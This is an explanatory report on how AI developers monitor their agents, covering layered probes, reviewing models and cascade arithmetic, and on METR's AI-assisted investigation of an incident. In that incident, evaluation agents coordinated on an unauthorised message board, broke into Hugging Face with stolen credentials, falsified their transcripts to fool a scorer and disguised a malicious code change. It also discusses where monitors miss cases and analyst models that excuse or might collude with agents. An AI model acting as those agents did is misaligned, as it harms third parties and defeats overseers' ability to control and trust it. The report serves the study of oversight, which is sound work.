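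The monitor found agents that tried to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet or plant instructions in their replies to users. In one case, what was apparently an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with commands, including one to delete files. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. OpenAI had found no sabotage or sandbagging, and most of the misbehaviour came from agents that were too eager to finish a task.

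The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. Catching those cases is a modest standard, because employees report only what they notice.

Having one of the strongest models read every run takes a lot of computation, and OpenAI later decided to monitor many more kinds of work. The new system starts with a check that needs much less computation and uses the more computationally demanding models on only part of the activity.

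### From a probe to a person

| Stage | What it examines | What it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: activation probes | The agent's internal activity at every token it generates | Possible problems, to the reviewing model |
| Layer 1: reviewing model | Tool calls and any available reasoning | Suspicious activity, to the investigating agent |
| Layer 2: investigating agent | The whole sequence of activity | Cases that need a wider search |
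| Layer 3: automated investigation | The run together with other logs | Likely violations, to people |
| Human response | The alert and the evidence behind it | A decision to dismiss the flag or pause the work |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which introduced the design in August, says the later layers use increasing amounts of computation to look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used by the agents it covers, though this varies considerably between kinds of training and evaluation.

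The probes can run on every token because they do so little work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes one way to build such a detector. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for studying the inside of models, collected a model's activations on simple code examples and subtracted one group's average from the other's:

direction = average activation when cheating − average activation when honest

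The more a new activation points in this direction, the higher its score. Scoring an activation of 10,000 numbers takes about 10,000 multiplications, while a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs roughly 100 billion to generate that token.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data. This suggests that a probe and a reviewing model have partly different weaknesses. But Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the test, so the same probe would have much lower precision for a developer whose agents rarely misbehave.

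Checking every token also creates many chances for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly fires on one harmless token in a million, and these errors are independent, it will flag almost 10% of harmless runs that are 100,000 tokens long. It will flag fewer runs if false alarms tend to cluster on neighbouring tokens.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so an ambiguous alert no longer leaves the agent running by default.

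An hour is soon enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but probably too late to stop an agent that emails confidential data in a single step.

### What a cascade gains and loses

A cascade is a sequence of checks in which each one examines only what the previous one passes on. It extends the both-flag rule from two monitors to several, so it removes false alarms at every stage but also misses some real cases.

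In the earlier example, 1,000 of the million runs are bad. Suppose, using invented rates, that the probes catch 80% of the bad runs and flag 5% of the good ones, and that each later layer passes on 95% of the bad runs it receives and 5% of the good ones.

| After | Bad runs still flagged | Good runs still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Layer 1 | 760 | 2,498 | 23% |
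| Layer 2 | 722 | 125 | 85% |
| Layer 3 | 686 | 6 | 99% |

At five minutes per flag, people could review the final 692 in about 58 hours, while reviewing everything the probes flagged would take more than 4,200 hours. But the cascade has missed 314 bad runs, including 200 at the first step, and no later layer will recover those 200 unless something other than a probe's flag sends them to it.

The final precision depends on each layer rejecting harmless runs that the previous layer flagged by mistake. If the layers tend to flag the same harmless runs, so that each later layer passes on 30% of those it receives instead of 5%, people will get about 1,350 false alarms instead of six.

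The cascade saves computation because only a small share of runs reach the layers that use a lot of it. Suppose a Layer 1 review uses 30% as much computation as the original run, a Layer 2 investigation three times as much, and a Layer 3 investigation 30 times as much. The cascade then adds about 5% to the total, whereas having the Layer 1 model read every run would add 30% before any follow-up. OpenAI's estimate of 20% suggests that its layers examine more activity than in this example, or use more computation to examine it.

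### A random share of the unflagged activity

Besides the activity that the probes flag, the reviewing model reportedly receives a random 5% of the rest, to find out what the probes miss. Without this sample, a lack of flags could mean either that the agents are behaving well or that the probes no longer recognise misbehaviour. The second becomes more likely after a change of model, because a new model's activations may represent the same behaviour differently.

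In the example, the probes leave 949,250 runs unflagged, 200 of them bad. A 5% sample contains about 47,500 runs and, on average, 10 bad ones. If the reviewing model recognises all 10, OpenAI can multiply by 20 to estimate that 200 of the unflagged runs are bad. The estimate is imprecise, because finding 10 bad runs in the sample is consistent with a true total of roughly 100 to 360. Sampling also leaves the other 190 bad runs undetected.

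The estimate depends on how well the reviewing model recognises bad runs that the probes missed. If it recognises only four of the 10 bad runs, the estimate is 80 missed runs instead of 200. This could easily happen, because bad runs that show few signs in the activations may also show few in the text. Layer 1 confirmed 760 of the bad runs that the probes flagged, so the probes would appear to have caught 760 out of 840, or 90%, when the correct figure is 80%.

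If the reviewing model misses the same share of flagged and unflagged bad runs, the misses cancel out and the 80% is correct. An operator can test whether the shares are equal by having people read some of the runs the reviewing model passed, but this is slow. With 200 bad runs among 949,250, a person would have to read about 4,700 to find one, which would take almost 400 hours at five minutes each.

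A sample without any bad runs doesn't show that none exist. Even if 58 unflagged runs were bad, there would be a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. A single catastrophic run that the probes miss has only a one in 20 chance of being selected. Random sampling therefore works well for measuring a common weakness but gives little protection against a rare disaster.

Sampling even a small percentage of runs adds substantially to the work. In the example, the 47,500 sampled runs nearly double the number that the reviewing model has to read, and it wrongly flags about 2,400 harmless ones, which go on to Layer 2. The total computation for monitoring rises from about 5% to about 7.5% of what the agents themselves use. The bad runs can't be counted until after those further checks, because almost everything the reviewing model flags in the sample is harmless.

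### Tests on known incidents and current traffic

OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (see "METR's use of AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident"). *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI discovered the agents' activity through an alert on July 19, eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By OpenAI's account, the monitor would therefore have paged the team more than nine days earlier.

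This is encouraging, but the monitor had an advantage that no monitor could have had in July. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's catch rate for the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed version includes those improvements, the test partly measures whether the monitor recognises behaviour that OpenAI had already taught it to recognise. A fairer test would be to tune the monitor on some incidents and try it on others.

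There are also few recorded incidents. If a monitor caught all of 20 unrelated incidents, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86%. Hundreds of transcripts from one incident don't solve this problem, because the agents face the same obstacles and copy one another. Incidents are also recorded only if somebody notices them, so the collection probably leaves out those that are hardest to detect.

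Audits of current internal traffic address some of these weaknesses. They use the work agents are doing now, with current models and tools, and can reveal behaviour that has never caused an incident. But nobody knows in advance which runs are bad. A team needs the recorded incidents to test whether the monitor recognises serious misbehaviour, and the audits to check whether it overlooks kinds of misbehaviour that occur in ordinary work.

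The same monitors can measure how a model's behaviour changes during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident and found that complex cheating became more common as training continued. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. Training rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later. Severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents also increased during a run that contributed to the model.

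A monitor that misses many cases can still show such a trend if its catch rate stays constant throughout training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists monitoring during training and deployment as one way to measure whether models behave as intended.

### The evaluation that nobody was monitoring

OpenAI found those trends only in retrospect. Its monitors weren't running on the July evaluation, so their catch rate made no difference. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated on the internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not applied monitoring to every use of tools. How much of the work is monitored at all is called coverage, and it limits what even a perfect monitor can find:

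share of all bad runs caught = share of bad runs that are monitored × catch rate on monitored runs

The first factor is easy to overestimate because developers usually report coverage as a share of traffic. Suppose 1,000 of a million runs are bad, and a monitor covers 99.9% of all runs and catches 80% of the bad ones it reads. If the bad runs are spread evenly, only one of them goes unmonitored. But if 300 of them are among the 1,000 unmonitored runs, the monitor catches only 56% of all bad runs. OpenAI's 99.9% figure from March also applied only to internal coding agents, not to evaluations.

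Misbehaviour is unlikely to be spread evenly across OpenAI's workload. The July evaluation used models with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to find out what they could do. It included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. The agents most in need of monitoring were working on a small, unusual part of the company's workload.

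Randomly sampling 5% of unflagged activity can't reveal an unmonitored evaluation, because the sample comes only from work that the probes already examine. To find one, a developer has to compare the monitor's records with an independent list of everything that is running, such as records of which jobs have used the company's computers.

By August 18, OpenAI required the new system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This would probably have covered the July evaluation, since the main model was comparable in scale to Sol. After deciding on August 7 that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking ability, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It had also paused many workloads until they could meet new security standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places monitoring alongside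 training for better behaviour, isolated computing environments and safeguards that block actions.

Better coverage would not have solved every problem in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, one internal team had noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of that communication. The 30-minute rule would help when an alert reaches the right team but remains unresolved, but not when one team's observation never reaches the people who would recognise what it means.

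### Anthropic's translations of internal activity

Anthropic also uses internal activity to monitor its models, but some of its tools produce text instead of a single score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction more accurate, so the description has to carry information that was in the activation.

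A probe tests for something chosen in advance, such as whether the model is cheating, while a description of the model's activations can also reveal something nobody thought to look for. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A monitor reading only the model's words would have had no direct evidence of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings with other methods.

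They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed agents without the tool and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Such an investigator resembles OpenAI's second layer and has a source of evidence that doesn't depend on what the suspect model writes.

The descriptions are not fully independent of the model under study. Both copies start out as that model, so they may share its misconceptions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested. A fluent description could include an invented detail that barely affects the reconstruction, so an operator would have to check it against another source before using it to accuse an agent.

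Writing a description also takes far more computation than calculating a probe's score, so it is better suited to selected moments than to every token. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that involved 481 million transcripts. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 40 million hours, or a full year of work for 20,000 people. At that scale, a developer needs a way to choose which transcripts to examine that takes little computation, whichever tool it uses afterwards.

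In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text were forming the basis of some of the company's production monitors, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI's design is similarly cautious, since a probe's flag leads to a review of the agent's actions and reasoning before anyone pauses the work.

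### Letting outsiders test the monitors

So far, most of the evidence about these systems comes from the companies that run them. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. Their organisation, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI.

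They propose six claims. The first is that monitors cover every context in which the developer uses its models internally. The second is that the monitors would detect agents operating inside the company beyond its control, and the third is that the monitors can be trusted. Separating these claims is useful because each could fail while the others hold. In July, the first claim failed because the monitor was missing. OpenAI's later conclusion that the monitor would have caught the activity concerns only the second claim.

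The claims also need different evidence. To test coverage, evaluators could compare a complete list of workloads with the monitors' records. To test detection, they could use labelled runs that the developer has never seen, so the developer could not have tuned the monitor on them. Trust is harder to establish because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Evaluators could have people or another company's model read a random sample of the same runs, but a different model may share some of the monitor's errors.

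An outside evaluator is less likely than the developer's own staff to have designed the system or to depend on its success. But the developer still controls access to the records, and an evaluator who sees only selected workloads can't confirm that coverage is complete. Apollo also offers its own monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) aims to let developers make a much stronger claim, that no model has ever tried to subvert its developer during internal use. Monitors can support this claim only to the extent that they would have caught an attempt. If they cover 90% of the places where an attempt could occur and catch 80% of attempts there, a single attempt has a 28% chance of going unflagged.

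## METR's use of AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident

When agents do something serious where no monitor is running, people have to work out afterwards what happened, from records that may be far too long for anyone to read. METR faced this problem in the Hugging Face incident and gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose reports then also had to be checked.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a task from the ExploitGym test. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages on an unauthorised board and looking for ways to cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitors were not running on this test (see "OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents"). On July 16, Hugging Face's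 *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describe the inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report before publication. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own account on the same day as the report.

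OpenAI eventually gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them. Three people working ten hours a day for six days could have read fewer than four transcripts.

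The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, often with each agent directing many others. This used about $400,000 worth of computation, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, too much for the investigators to check in full. The investigators read many messages and some parts of transcripts themselves, but an analyst agent had usually picked out those parts.

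GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the analysts' material included at least 122 of those agents' transcripts. METR had reason to be wary of Sol because it had found in June that the model cheated too often for its ability to be measured properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

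### Checking whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search can miss agents that took part in less obvious ways, and the investigators couldn't tell from the selected transcripts how many it had missed. By their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts and a full copy of the message board. They could draw messages from the board at random and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. If the set of transcripts were complete, they would find the author every time.

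In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and an analyst traced only three of those to their authors. OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six of the same 15. It also repeated the test on 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack.

| Search | Attack messages | Share traced | Range consistent with the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI, same messages | 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
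| OpenAI, larger sample | About 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |

The first two searches covered the same messages, so random sampling can't explain why their results differ. METR's analyst had missed at least half of the authors that a search could find. Such misses make a dataset look less complete than it is. OpenAI estimated that this one was roughly 30% complete, and it had no obvious reason to understate that figure, since it had chosen the transcripts itself. But all three searches failed to find an author for most of the attack messages, which was enough to show that the investigators needed more transcripts.

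OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it used a simple text search for all ExploitGym runs from the days of the incident that mentioned the main board. The investigators drew another 100 messages. An analyst found the exact action that had written 93 of them and attributed six more to particular agents, leaving one without an author. (The breakdown on Redwood Research's website lists seven messages instead of six, so its rows add up to 101. The difference hardly affects the result.)

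The 93 matches are the stronger evidence, because anyone with the transcript can compare the message with the action that created it. Most of the other attributions rest on clues such as the agent's name and the subject of the message. Names are not always reliable, since one agent admitted accidentally posting as another. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. This is a reasonable estimate, but with a sample of only 100, the true figure could be slightly below 95%. They estimate that the transcripts record only a little over 90% of the activity, because many have gaps or end early.

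This test can't detect agents that joined the attack without using the main board. The agents also communicated in other places, both on OpenAI's systems and outside them. The investigators judged from their scans of the transcripts that only a small minority of the communication happened there.

Some of the gaps arose because an agent's computing environment reset and erased the latest part of its transcript. To estimate this loss separately, the investigators took the resets whose duration they could estimate with some confidence and assumed that the others were similar. They calculated that resets had erased the transcripts for 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. They then lowered the figure to 3–4%, for reasons that OpenAI removed from the report as confidential.

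In the tracing test, two of the 100 messages came from a period that a reset had erased. The investigators consider this consistent with 3–4%, but it is consistent with any share from about 0.2% to 7%. The original figure of 7.5% fits less well, since it would produce two or fewer such messages only about 2% of the time. Agreement between two such different methods is stronger evidence than a repeat of either one. But readers can't check the adjustment that brought the results closer together, and Wijk and colleagues don't say whether they made it before or after comparing the results.

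The larger dataset also changed the investigators' findings. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent that coordinated hundreds of others.

### Reconstructing when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times within the time and computation available. Without them, the investigators could not work out the order in which different agents made their discoveries.

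With help from an analyst, they built a program that found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server. The program then spaced the steps between those moments evenly in time. If an agent saw that it was 10:00 and, ten steps later, that it was 10:20, the program would date the fifth step to 10:10. But if the first step had taken 15 minutes and the other nine had taken equal time, the fifth would have ended at about 10:17.

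To measure such errors, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and compared the estimate with the real value. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

These figures overstate the program's accuracy on the transcripts as a whole. Known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another known time nearby, whereas an action in a sparse part of a transcript might not. The largest error in the test was about nine hours. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI to look up the exact times of 20 actions in its records. The program was right to within seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such actions.

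The last result is probably a better guide to a typical estimate than the median of 12 seconds. But ten actions are too few to reliably find occasional large errors. If one estimate in ten were wrong by hours, a sample of ten would miss these errors entirely about 35% of the time.

An error of a few minutes in an estimated time barely affects a chart of hourly activity, but it can reverse the order of two discoveries. In one case, the analysis appeared to show an agent falsifying its transcript before the message board existed. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, that the estimated time was far off, or that the event was not falsification. They noticed the problem because the date was implausible, and might have missed an equally large error that produced a plausible date.

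### Searches that missed what they were looking for

The investigators ran 12 searches, which they called sweeps, over all the transcripts to find particular kinds of behaviour. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and listed the entries that showed the behaviour, with an explanation and an importance rating from 1 to 5 for each. Another analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote a summary.

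An early sweep for deception missed the falsified transcripts. The investigators found some while following up that sweep's results, so they added a sweep specifically for tampering. It led them to at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of a tool call. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The new sweep also missed some cases, including tampering by the agent that had started the main message board.

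The tampering sweep used the same model as the earlier one, but with a more specific question. Similarly, a sweep for attempts to delete messages found a way of communicating that the sweep for hidden communication had missed. Asking the same model a different question can therefore find things it missed, even though its errors on any one question may be highly correlated.

The counts also depend on the exact criteria. The investigators report that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but some earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Much of that difference could come from the criteria, so it doesn't necessarily mean that either figure is wrong.

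False alarms were easier to handle when there were few flags. A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine, and people could read all ten. Another search found 351 messages triggered when the ExploitGym scorer ran, but the investigators expected most of them to be false alarms. When a classifier could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer, they combined the two categories in their charts.

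The investigators could sometimes use a second record to tell which count to trust. They used the transcripts to build a database of about 110,000 apparently different messages, but the copy of the board contained only about 70,000 messages and files. They think the database included many messages that agents had tried and failed to post, as well as some duplicates.

Analysts also made errors that no sweep could catch. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported several invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators could have caught the first error by counting the records behind the chart, and the second by recalculating the differences. These checks require little judgement, but someone has to think of doing them, and the analysts' thousand pages contained many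 claims.

### Why a second analyst repeated the first one's mistake

Shared errors of judgement are harder to find. During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

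The investigators had another Sol analyst review the episode. It left the first account uncorrected and suggested that the account might have made the behaviour sound too serious. It pointed out that the agent may have believed it had the owner's approval, and that it had approval from the other agents on the message board, but those agents were also taking part in the attack, so their approval was no excuse.

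Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A second Sol analyst has the same tendency and reads the same justifications. In terms of the Eckhardt–Lee formula, the transcript was an input on which Sol was likely to fail, so more votes from Sol would probably have repeated the lenient verdict. The second analyst also knew the first's conclusion, so its opinion was not independent.

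An analyst model from another company might have been less forgiving, although models from different companies also share many errors (see "How often different models make the same mistake"). The investigators could also divide the judgement into factual questions, such as whether the agent had permission from the owner of the credentials and whether the description matched the change. An analyst can look for the answers in the transcript without deciding whether the agent meant well, and a person can then judge the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues say that better prompts could partly fix many of the problems they had with their analysts, and that changing the prompts during the inquiry improved the results somewhat.

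When investigators know that an analyst is lenient, they can't easily rely on its opinion, even when it might be right. In one case, an agent preferred an option because it would look "less suspicious". The analyst, Sol, argued that the agent was thinking of an automated filter, not a person. This is quite possible, but because Sol tends to excuse agents, somebody else has to check.

### What the investigators could not rule out

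The analysts might also have lied. During the incident, Sol agents had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity they knew was out of bounds. The investigators worried that reading about this might make their analysts more likely to collude with the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have detected any. METR had described Sol's misbehaviour in the June tests as fairly overt, but this is only slightly reassuring because METR may have missed misbehaviour that was better hidden.

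A program can catch an analyst's invented quotation by searching the transcript for the exact words, but that search can't show that the analyst left out an incriminating passage. To find the omission, the investigators would have to read the transcript themselves or happen to ask another analyst the right question. An omission caused by leniency would also look the same as a deliberate one.

The transcripts and the message board could be misleading too. Every falsified tool call that the investigators found was a small and obvious test. More thorough tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, but the investigators thought agents capable of it would probably have left some intermediate cases as well, and they found none. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so the agents could have changed or deleted messages first. The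 investigators considered this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it and the observed attempts had failed.

Nearly all the investigators' data came from OpenAI. They could request more but could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI attested that it had not removed anything from the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But if OpenAI had accidentally left the same group of agents out of both the transcripts and the copy of the board, the tracing test would not have revealed it. The investigators could not question the internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

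Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors their AI analysts made. But they say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The reading times support this. If the investigators had read four random transcripts in full, they would have understood those four agents much better, but there was about a 75% chance that none of the four would have contained any of the falsified tool calls.

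### How well each finding is supported

The evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face comes from both companies' records and does not depend on METR's analysts. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

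Hugging Face's records also support the end of the timeline, since the company reported cutting off the attackers on July 13, when the transcripts show agents losing access. But its records contained limited information about who was attacking. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and an employee who helped write its technical account referred to "the agent" in the singular. Investigators needed OpenAI's transcripts and the copy of the message board to establish that about 700 agents had taken part.

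Agreement between OpenAI's report and METR's is weaker confirmation, because OpenAI drew on METR's investigation and commented on METR's drafts, though the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The two reports also differ in places. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, while OpenAI reports 14. Both counts may be right if only two of the 14 still worked, but neither report explains the difference.

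| Finding | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main board | Text search of transcripts, and 99 of 100 messages attributed to agents | A few transcripts may be missing |
| Activity on the board peaked on July 11 | Reconstructed times, usually accurate to within minutes | Errors of hours in some places |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | Sweep by Sol, with some visible mismatches between commands and results | Sweep known to miss cases |
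| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sweep by Sol | No measured catch rate or false-alarm rate |
| Most attackers wanted information about the scorer | An analyst's labels for 100 agents | Nobody inspected the labels carefully |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Sweeps and summaries by Sol | Sol tends to excuse deception |

The analyst labelled 97 of the 100 agents as interested in the scorer and judged this to be the main motive of about 60%. This finding has some support besides the labels, because the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks, and one had confirmed that the method worked. They therefore had less reason to break into Hugging Face for answers than to find out whether the scorer would accept the ones they had. The 60% figure is rough, because an agent that wanted to see earlier solutions might have been looking for answers, information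 about the scorer, or both.

An unknown catch rate weakens some findings more than others. The investigators report that agents very rarely considered telling a human about the attack or the cheating, and that none of the agents they found considering it did so. Their sweep found three to six such agents. Even if it caught only one in ten, the true number would be 30 to 60, less than 5% of the agents in the dataset.

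The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less certain, because Sol had to classify each action as deceptive or not. If Sol mislabeled most deceptive actions as honest, its summaries would also show little deception. The investigators could test for this by writing passages in which an agent clearly deceives a person, inserting them into copies of the transcripts, and counting how many Sol flags.
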